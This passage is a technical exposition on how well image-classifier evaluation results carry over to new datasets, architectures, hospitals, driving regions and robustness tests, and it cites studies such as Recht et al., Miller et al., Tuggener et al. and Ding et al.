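Results vary between architectures too, and an architecture can do unusually well or badly on a particular dataset. Statisticians call this an interaction. Let the variance between architectures be u² and the variance of the interaction v². If a team tests m architectures on each of k datasets, and the test sets are large enough for the choice of images not to matter, the variance of the overall average is

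u²/m + t²/k + v²/(mk)

With invented values of 2 points for u, 3 for t and 2 for v, a team that can afford nine combinations could spend them in these ways:

| Architectures | Datasets | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3.14 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.19 |

Testing nine architectures on one dataset gives the worst result here because datasets differ more than architectures do. A larger u could change the order. A team that tests only one architecture or only one dataset cannot separate the interaction between architecture and dataset from the other effects.

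A test on one dataset can sometimes show which models will be more accurate on another. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that for many distribution shifts, models with higher accuracy on the original data also had higher accuracy on the shifted data, whatever their architecture. This relation was weaker for some other shifts, including certain artificial image corruptions and a set of tissue samples. Similarly, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) reports that some patterns from earlier research hold for only some of the tasks it covers.

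In language models, how results on two datasets relate can depend heavily on the model. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained models from two families to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. They tracked each model's accuracy on seven unfamiliar test sets during training. After removing the part that accuracy on familiar data could predict, they checked whether the results on each pair of test sets rose and fell together. For some pairs, the results moved together in one model but in opposite directions in another. A good result on one unfamiliar test set is therefore poor evidence about another, at least for this task and these models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters.

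Models with the same architecture and training data can still behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from early data. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, and also if β = 0.4 per day and D = 5 days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but in the standard model about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 15 per cent with the second.

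D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common CNN, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

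A repeat of the experiment used ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 such photographs, against 3,712 in the standard test set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not easily explain the greater variation (p = 0.007).

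A paper that reports one training run tests one of the many models its method could have produced. Likewise, a manufacturer who retrains a network with a new seed has a new model to test, even if the score on the old test set is unchanged.

### From many datasets to one product

A developer who wants to use published results to predict the error of a product faces a larger uncertainty than the standard error of μ. The product's conditions have a dataset effect of their own, with variance t², which adds to the uncertainty about the average. Leaving aside the small contribution from the choice of images, the standard deviation of the prediction error is

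t√(1 + 1/k)

With t = 3, this is 4.24 points after one dataset and 3.16 after nine, and it never falls below 3 no matter how many datasets the developer adds. But testing on 10,000 images drawn at random from the product's own conditions measures its error there with a standard error of about 0.22 points. So nine good datasets from elsewhere can provide strong evidence for a method, while a product that uses it may still need data from its own conditions.

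When failures are dangerous, developers hope to see none at all in testing. The rule of three gives the failure rate that a clean record can support. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The developer can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of no more than about 3/n. This is the calculation behind the earlier figure of 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 inputs without a mistake. Supporting a rate of one in a million takes about three million trials.

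The bound assumes independent trials, but frames from the same video are correlated. Suppose 10,000 frames come from ten drives of 1,000 frames each, and results within a drive have a correlation of 0.5. If we apply the formula for similar datasets to the frames of each drive, the whole collection is worth about 20 independent frames, and the bound rises from 0.03 per cent to roughly 14 per cent.

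The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions in which the developer tested. If a tenth of the 10,000 trials took place in fog, the failure rate in fog could be as high as about 3 in 1,000 while the overall rate stayed within the bound of 3 in 10,000, so the overall rate could exceed the bound in a foggier place. If no trials took place in fog, the test gives no bound for fog.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, therefore propose searching for situations that a test set leaves out and adding them. They tried this on a stop-sign recogniser, starting from GTSRB, and on a system that finds railway tracks in images. Measured performance fell in both cases, as they intended, because the added images exposed weaknesses that the original test sets had missed. A test set like this is good for finding faults, but it contains a higher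 proportion of hard cases than the system would meet in operation. To get a failure rate from it, the developer has to weight each kind of case by how often it occurs in use.

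## Do accuracy and model rankings hold on data from elsewhere?

Models' scores can change on new data, and so can their order from best to worst. Suppose three networks score 95, 93 and 90 per cent on a familiar test set, and 80, 76 and 70 per cent on photographs from another country. Accuracy has fallen by 15 to 20 points, but the order is the same. A developer choosing between the networks needs the order to carry over, while one arguing that a product is safe needs the accuracy itself to do so.

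In the variance formula for architectures and datasets, the dataset effect shifts every model's accuracy by the same amount. Apart from chance in training and sampling, only the interaction between architecture and dataset can change the models' ranking. The ranking could therefore be stable even where accuracy is not.

### Evidence that the order holds

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they used the same collection of thumbnails, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they took pictures from Flickr that were uploaded at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check them. They ran existing models on the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images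 and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. Yet the order hardly changed. ResNet-152, a large CNN, was 21st on both versions of ImageNet. The model in first place dropped to third and the one in fourth place rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them on the old images. A straight line predicts the new ImageNet accuracy well:

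new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152 scored 78.3 per cent on the old images, so the line predicts 66.7 per cent on the new ones. It actually scored 67.0.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because their new images were slightly harder. They could recover almost the original ImageNet accuracies by using only the easiest images they had collected, so a published accuracy figure can depend heavily on how strictly someone filtered the test images. If the drop had come from a decade of tuning models against the same test images, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy, but they tended to lose less than older ones, particularly on CIFAR-10. Chance in the choice of images could account for only about one percentage point of the drop.

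Miller and colleagues, discussed earlier, extended this to more than 3,000 trained models. After rescaling both accuracies, they report R², the share of the variation in new accuracy explained by a straight line that predicts it from old accuracy. R² was 0.997 for one rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world.

They also proved that such a line should appear in a simplified case. Two classes are round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and the new data multiply the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ. The new data also shift the clouds in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary, approximately

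Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95 per cent accuracy drops to about 87.5 per cent and one with 99 per cent drops to about 94.8. Both lose accuracy, but the better one stays ahead. The proof requires the random direction to be unrelated to the models. The line also breaks down if the new data have a different pattern of variation. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images.

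Rebuilt test sets resemble the originals, so they are a fairly gentle test of whether model rankings hold. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping its size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class. They chose classes that ImageNet lacks, took the images from a huge web collection by matching captions to class names, and did not have anyone check the labels. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97 per cent of the time.

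Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known architectures from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet (2012) to recent CNNs and a vision transformer, and gave each the same tuning budget. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet, but the ranking was exactly the same. The models' improvements relative to AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99. Some of the nine are so close on ImageNet that chance variation in training could have swapped their order. They also warn that stable rankings don't make a benchmark's scores valid measures of what a model can do.

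Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, used the same source of images to recreate ImageNet with its original classes. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the copy. They attribute the difference to how the images were selected. ImageNet's makers chose pictures by looking at them, which favours stereotypical views of an object, while searching by caption lets in more variety. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark results can establish, summarises the results from both new datasets as large drops in accuracy with stable model rankings.

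### Evidence that the order changes

These results all concern fairly general photographs or benchmark-like tasks. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether better ImageNet models are also better on images collected for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned (further trained) 19 ImageNet models, with accuracies from 57 to 83 per cent, on six such datasets. The tasks were recognising animals in photographs from automatic cameras, grading diabetic eye disease, locating proteins in microscope images, detecting melanoma, diagnosing diseased cassava leaves and classifying land use from satellite pictures.

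Among models with more than 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, higher ImageNet accuracy brought little benefit on four of the six tasks. Ten more points on ImageNet were associated with a gain of about half a point for melanoma and about a tenth of a point for eye disease. Proteins were the main exception, with a gain of nearly three points, followed by the animal photographs with about one.

Accuracy on a task can fail to rise with ImageNet accuracy simply because the task is too easy. Most models already scored above 99 per cent on the satellite pictures. There was clearly room to improve on eye disease, where the best entry in a public competition scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians (1 is perfect). Fang and colleagues improved their results by using extra training data, larger images and more varied image alterations, but a better ImageNet architecture did not help. With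 those training changes, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890.

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, found even larger changes in order. They generated 500 CNN architectures at random, all needing a similar amount of computation, and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. They compared the orders using Spearman's rank correlation. With no ties, it is

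ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two datasets. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. If two neighbours out of nine swap places, it is still 0.98.

| Dataset | Classes | Rank correlation with ImageNet | With the version of ImageNet closest in number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
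| Insects | 291 | 0.967 | 0.950 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.517 | 0.608 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.476 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.476 | 0.595 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.001 | 0.106 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.104 | 0.450 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.380 | 0.186 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.436 | 0.294 |

The average correlation with ImageNet scores was only 0.19. For power lines, which matter to low-flying aircraft, choosing an architecture by its ImageNet score would have been worse than choosing at random. We can learn little from the result on the concrete dataset, because nearly all the networks were almost perfect on it.

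The last column comes from a further experiment in which Tuggener and colleagues randomly deleted most of ImageNet's classes to make versions with 100, 10, 5 and 2 classes. The model ranking on the two-class version was practically unrelated to the ranking on the full dataset, although the images came from the same source. When they compared each dataset with the version closest to it in number of classes, the average correlation rose to 0.507. Many safety-critical tasks have very few classes, such as tumour or no tumour, so this difference from ImageNet may matter a good deal.

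### Why these studies disagree

Several of the studies compared results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and they got different answers. Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy on the two datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt found that models ranked in the same order on both, within the margin of error. Tuggener and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation. Since the dataset is the same, the difference must come mostly from the models and how they were trained.

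Salaudeen and Hardt chose architectures that had each marked an advance on ImageNet, and the best was 28 points ahead of the worst. Differences that large usually persist when the data changes. Tuggener and colleagues compared small networks that needed similar amounts of computation and had not been selected for performance, and they trained them briefly. These networks differed mainly in shape, and the best shape depends on the task. For example, the best networks on ImageNet were fairly deep, but error rose with depth on the power line and natural scene datasets.

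The strength of the correlation also depends on which models a study includes. In Fang and colleagues' results, the relation between ImageNet and the practical tasks looks strong when AlexNet and other old models are included, and becomes much less certain without them. *BioBench* (2025) reports the same pattern for 46 pretrained vision models on nine biology tasks. The rank correlation with ImageNet was 0.55 across all the models and 0.42 among those above 75 per cent on ImageNet. In that higher-scoring group, the model with the better ImageNet score did worse on biology in about 30 per cent of comparisons. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compares ResNet-50 networks that differ in how they learned from unlabelled images. Their ranks shifted even between ImageNet and variants of it. Engineers mostly choose between good, recent models, so the correlations within narrow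 ranges of models are the ones relevant to them.

The kind of new data also affects whether rankings hold. Recht and Miller mostly tested already trained models on new images with the same labels, whereas Fang and Tuggener retrained the models for a new task. Retraining can't fully explain the different results, since Salaudeen and Hardt also retrained the models and the order held. But their dataset, ImageNot, has as many classes as ImageNet, and both consist of web images. Fang and colleagues found that their six practical datasets differed more from ImageNet, on a standard measure of the difference between image sets, than the web datasets of earlier studies did. For four of the six, they also found that a model's average score on the other practical datasets predicted its score on that dataset better than its ImageNet score did. A developer of medical software would probably learn more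 from a few medical datasets than from another web benchmark.

Model rankings can also reverse for reasons unrelated to architecture. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to make accuracy on familiar data negatively correlated with accuracy on data from elsewhere. A model can then gain accuracy on familiar data by relying more on features that cause errors elsewhere. This possibility is hard to dismiss in medicine, where labels are often uncertain.

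On balance, model rankings are fairly reliable when the models differ a lot in accuracy and the new task is like the old one. They are unreliable on specialised images when the models are close in accuracy.

### Accuracy in driving

The level of accuracy is far less dependable than the ranking of models, and in driving it can fall sharply. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, 2020) studied detectors that use lidar to draw a three-dimensional box around each car. They converted five driving datasets to one format, trained a detector on each and tested it on all five. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was more than 70 per cent of their combined volume. The scores below are average precision out of 100, which penalises both missed cars and false alarms. They cover the easiest cases, unobstructed cars within 30 metres.

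| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (Germany) | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse (US) | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes (US and Singapore) | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft (US) | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo (US) | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

Each column is a test dataset. A detector trained on KITTI scored 82.5 on KITTI and 11.9 on Waymo, where a detector trained on Waymo scored 85.3. Scores also fell when a detector trained on one American dataset was tested on another, though usually by less. However, the detector trained on nuScenes did about as well on Lyft as on nuScenes, probably because nuScenes has a sparser lidar and is a harder test for any detector.

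Most of the drop came from differences in car size. When Wang and colleagues accepted boxes with less than 40 per cent overlap on KITTI, the detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the local one, which shows they were finding the cars but drawing boxes of the wrong size. Lidar captures only the near side of a car, so the detector estimates the rest from the cars in its training data. At the time, Germany's best-selling car was the Volkswagen Golf, about four metres long, and the best-selling vehicle in the US was a Ford pickup, about five metres long. When the researchers gave each detected car its true size, the KITTI detector's score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1.

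This suggested a simple correction. They calculated the difference in average car length, width and height between the two places, resized the cars in the training data to match, and trained the detector a little more. The correction needs only average car sizes, which one could get from sales records.

| KITTI detector tested on Waymo | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.9 |
| With the size difference added to its predicted boxes | 16.2 |
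| Trained further on resized cars | 53.3 |
| Trained further on ten labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
| Detector trained on Waymo | 85.3 |

Adding the size difference directly to the predicted boxes helped little because the detector had already enlarged some of them, so the correction overshot. Even the best fix left a gap of 14 points in the easiest cases. A developer could easily overlook the cause, because a specification such as "city streets, daytime, clear weather" fits both Karlsruhe and much of California and doesn't include car size.

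Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. *GBlobs* (2025), which also uses KITTI, Waymo and nuScenes, still reports that lidar detectors with standard training transfer poorly, and proposes describing the local shape of surfaces to help them. Single-camera detectors have the added difficulty of working out distance from a flat image. In *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), a detector trained on nuScenes, with the camera 1.51 metres above the ground, performed very poorly on data from a robot with its camera at 0.75 metres. The study concludes that generalisation to unseen datasets remains a big problem for single-camera 3D detection, unlike 2D detection, which draws flat boxes on an image.

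Detectors perform much better when developers can adapt them to the place where they will be used. *MonoCT* (2025) describes a method for adapting a single-camera detector with unlabelled images from the new place. A detector adapted from Lyft to KITTI achieved 83 to 96 per cent of the bird's-eye-view performance of one trained on KITTI with labels. Developers still need data from the new place, including some labelled data to check that the adaptation has worked.

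*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that datasets define their categories differently, so a detector can lose points for finding an object correctly but giving it a label the other dataset doesn't use. Part of a measured drop may therefore come from the labels rather than the model's vision. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by looking only at cars. *MAGneT-3D* (2026) benchmarks camera detectors that follow objects over time, using nuScenes, Waymo, Lyft and ONCE. It averages each detector's scores over the datasets that detector was not trained on, so researchers have to report how well the detector does on data from elsewhere. The paper's maps show that where objects appear around the car differs markedly between the four datasets.

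### Accuracy in medicine

In medicine, data from elsewhere usually means data from another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained CNNs to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them across three US hospital systems, using 158,323 X-rays in all. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new ones from the original hospitals. The networks could also identify the hospital system an X-ray came from with very high accuracy. If pneumonia is more common in one hospital, a network can improve its score by recognising the hospital, but this doesn't work on X-rays from elsewhere.

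In a later study of children's pneumonia, scores fell on a second dataset but the top-ranked model stayed the same. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* compares four CNNs on a public dataset from Guangzhou and on one from a hospital in Hainan, where doctors had confirmed the diagnoses more thoroughly. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was as much as 0.19 lower in Hainan. The VGG network's F1 score for viral pneumonia fell by 0.32. Seresnet50 performed best on both datasets.

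Accuracy does not always carry over to data from elsewhere, as tests on tissue slides show. Miller and colleagues trained many models to detect breast cancer that had spread, using slides from several hospitals. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and a model's accuracy at the familiar hospitals barely predicted how well it would handle those differences.

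So it matters how many places the data come from. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* recounts that in 2020, Kaushal and colleagues looked at where the US patients in 56 deep-learning studies came from and found that 34 states were not represented in any of them. Broader testing is possible, as the same paper shows by testing its own tool for spotting bleeding in the brain on scans from 204 cities in 44 states.

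Such breadth still appears to be unusual. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, published in 2026, examines 171 studies of models in clinical use. Among the 164 that reported a location, 28.7 per cent of the patient groups were from China and 18.9 per cent were from the US. Only seven studies included patients from more than one country, and no group came from a low-income country.

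Studies of approved products give similar results. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023. Public documents gave the test locations for only 127 of them (18.4 per cent), with a median of four sites, and the sample size for 323, with a median of 300. Even if a device made no errors on 300 independent cases, that would support only the claim that its error rate is at most about 1 per cent for patients like those in the sample. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* extends the count to December 2025. It could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials that followed patients forward in time.

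These counts cover only what companies and regulators made public, and some manufacturers have surely tested at more sites than they reported. But a hospital considering a device can't rely on unpublished tests, and if the published ones cover only four hospitals, it has little basis for predicting the device's error rate on its own scanner and patients.

### Do large pretrained models close the gap?

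Many developers now start from a model already trained on a very large general collection and fine-tune it on their own data. Its training data is far more varied, so one might expect it to lose less accuracy in a new place.

Miller and colleagues found that whether pretraining changes the relation between accuracy on old and new data depends on the task. Fine-tuned ImageNet models did better than models trained from scratch on both old and new CIFAR-10 images. But the relation was the same for both groups, so the fine-tuned models lost about as much accuracy on the new images as one would expect of any model with their accuracy on the old ones. The same was true of satellite images. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretraining did change the relation, perhaps because ImageNet includes more camera angles than the wildlife data. For tissue slides, pretraining did not make accuracy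 at a new hospital any more predictable.

Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without training them on it. The accuracy gap between the old and new test sets was smaller than for models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but it did not disappear. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting a model to one dataset, and part from the new images being harder.

The CLIP models, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web, are a stronger test of scale. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on their six practical datasets, and a large one beat all the earlier models on four of the six. Among networks with the same architecture, the additional data helped on three datasets (animals, proteins and cassava leaves). They suspect that a big enough web collection will cover almost any benchmark made from web pictures but may not cover retinal photographs or satellite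 images. The same doubt applies to lidar, which has little in common with web photographs.

Pretraining on data that seem closer to the task is not always better. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) compares two copies of one CNN on dental X-rays. The copy pretrained on ImageNet reached an average F1 score of 0.979, and the copy pretrained on chest X-rays reached 0.937. Those scores come from the study's own collection of images, so they do not measure how much performance would drop at a new clinic.

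Large pretrained models have raised accuracy and narrowed some gaps, but a developer can't assume that a particular gap has closed. The results from *BioBench* suggest that picking the best pretrained model for specialised images has become harder, because the leading models score similarly on ImageNet.

### Choosing a model and certifying one

Models keep the same ranking in a new place if their accuracy there is always an increasing function of their accuracy at the original site. But accuracy could fall from 99 per cent to 98 or to 60 without changing the ranking. Finding the relationship between the two accuracies requires testing at least a few models on labelled data from the new place, and a developer who has such data can use them to test the product directly.

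Not knowing g hardly matters when choosing between models. If one pedestrian detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians at home and another misses 2 per cent, and in a new city they miss 6 and 9 per cent, the developer was right to prefer the first. A developer is most likely to rank two models wrongly when they are nearly equal. The wrong choice is then often only slightly worse, and the developer can correct it by testing a shortlist on local data.

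The developer still has to rank the models by the right measure. On the melanoma data, Fang and colleagues found that the models' ranking followed their ImageNet ranking more closely under plain accuracy than under a measure suited to a rare disease. Only 8.8 per cent of the images showed a melanoma, so a model that never detected one would have been about 91 per cent accurate.

A certifier has to decide whether a model's error rate is low enough, and even the best of several candidates may be unsafe. If the safety case for the first pedestrian detector states a miss rate of 1 per cent, that figure is wrong by a factor of six in the new city, even though the ranking used to choose the detector was correct. The stated miss rate has to come from tests in the conditions where the car will drive.

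## Do robustness results hold on other datasets and architectures?

Accuracy can also fall in a familiar place if the images are altered. Adversarial robustness is the ability to stay accurate when an attacker makes small changes to the images, and corruption robustness is the same ability under unintended changes such as blur, sensor noise, fog or snow.

To measure corruption robustness, researchers disturb the test images, usually with software, and count the errors. For adversarial robustness, they have to consider the worst change an attacker could make. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which

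f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label of image x, and ε is usually the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Researchers can't try every δ, so they run attack programs and count an image as safe if none succeeds. This can overestimate the share of safe images, because a better attack might have succeeded, but it can't underestimate it.

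### Why MNIST is unusual

The most popular defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, report that it gave 89.3 per cent robust accuracy on MNIST with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it gave only 45.8 per cent, although ε was 8/255, about a tenth as large. The best networks for the two datasets differed by less than three percentage points in ordinary accuracy.

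Much of the difference seems to come from MNIST's pixels, most of which are nearly black or nearly white. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82 per cent of them are near 0 and 8 per cent near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a pixel from 0.05 to 0.35, but it still rounds to 0. Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can be changed enough to round differently. On these figures, they make up about 7.5 per cent of an image, or about 60 of its 784 pixels.

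*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) cites evidence that networks adversarially trained on MNIST learn filters that act as thresholds. When the researchers built thresholds into the network, it became robust with far fewer training images.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found that the leading defence on MNIST was not much better than simply rounding the pixel values. It was also about as vulnerable as an undefended network to an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount, because such changes easily cross a rounding threshold. The ranking of defences could also depend on the perturbation limit ε. The leading defence did better at 0.3, but a version of their own model that rounds its inputs would have done better at 0.35.

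In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten published defences and found that good results on MNIST often did not hold on CIFAR-10. The defence they describe as the most effective on MNIST did nothing on CIFAR-10. One defence, which added randomness to the network, did make attacks on CIFAR-10 considerably harder. They advised researchers to test defences on several datasets rather than on MNIST alone. Xu and colleagues tested their retrained network only on MNIST, so the same caution applies to it.

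### Changing the pixels but not the task

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in much more than their pixel values, so comparing them can't show what causes the gap. Ding and colleagues therefore changed the pixel values while keeping the objects recognisable. They smoothed MNIST's digits to produce more greys, and pushed CIFAR-10's pixels towards 0 or 1 with the formula

x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

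where x is the old pixel value and p sets the strength. Nothing changes at p = 2. At p = 16 a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.91, and as p grows without limit every pixel becomes 0 or 1. For each version of a dataset they trained new networks and tested them on that same version, so no network had to deal with unfamiliar images.

| Version | Accuracy after ordinary training (%) | Robust accuracy after adversarial training (%) |
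|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 (less contrast) | 93.8 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, rounded to 0 or 1 | 80.3 | 79.7 |

On the p = 16 version of CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy was two points lower than on the original and robust accuracy was 36 points higher. The labels, training method and ε were the same.

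Ding and colleagues tested two ways in which stronger contrast might raise robust accuracy just by making the attacker's fixed budget smaller in comparison. The first is that pixels near 0 or 1 leave less room for changes, because values can't go outside that range. Letting the attacks go outside it made almost no difference. The second is that stronger contrast moves the classes further apart. When they adjusted the contrast of several MNIST versions until the classes were equally far apart, robust accuracy still differed, at 90.3 per cent for a smoothed version, 95.5 for the original and 98.6 for the rounded one. They could not fully explain the effect.

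They also give a mathematical example of two equally easy tasks that differ in robustness. Suppose each of an image's d pixels is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In one task, the label depends on whether the first pixel is above ½. In the other, it depends on whether the sum of all the pixels is above d/2. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes on either task. An attacker can defeat the one-pixel rule only if that pixel is within ε of ½, which happens in a share 2ε of images. For the sum, the share is at least

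1 − 1/(4dε²)

With ε = 0.1 and 784 pixels, the attacker succeeds on 20 per cent of images in the one-pixel task and on at least 96.8 per cent in the task that depends on the sum of all pixels. The second rate is higher because changing every pixel by 0.1 in the same direction moves the sum by 78.4, and the sum's standard deviation is only about 8.

Brightness had a similar effect in practice. When Ding and colleagues made CIFAR-10 images lighter or darker, ordinary accuracy hardly changed but robust accuracy varied widely. A developer who uses the same training method on images from two cameras could therefore get different robustness just because the cameras' exposure settings differ.

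A dataset can be harder to classify but easier to defend, so choosing a harder dataset doesn't solve the problem either. On Fashion-MNIST, the clothing dataset, ordinary accuracy was 92.7 per cent and robust accuracy was 65.3 per cent. On a version showing only the outlines of the clothes, ordinary accuracy fell to 88.3 per cent but robust accuracy rose to 86.6 per cent.

### From artificial disturbances to natural ones

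Software can add noise or fog to any image, so most tests of robustness use artificial disturbances. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examines whether success on these tests carries over to unmodified images from new sources. The study evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, which included artificial corruptions, adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts. Two of the natural shifts were the rebuilt ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues and similar-looking frames from videos.

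A model can do better on new images simply because it is better on all images. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one. The function β gives the new accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. On the straight line that Recht and colleagues found, for example, a model with 80 per cent on the old images should get 68.6 per cent on the new ones. If it gets 70.6, its effective robustness is two points.

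Effective robustness on the rebuilt test set had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Most techniques for improving robustness gave no effective robustness on the natural shifts. Training on much more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and inconsistent. At best, it reduced the drop on the rebuilt test set from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted from β. The correlations may be low partly because the models differed little on this test set, where even the best of the highly accurate models were only about two points above expectation.

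On video frames, by contrast, adversarially trained models had average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another, so attacks seem to have something in common with the small differences between neighbouring frames. But these models were less accurate to begin with. On the first set, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were still 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than versions without the defence, so choosing by effective robustness alone would have meant choosing the model that was less accurate on those frames.

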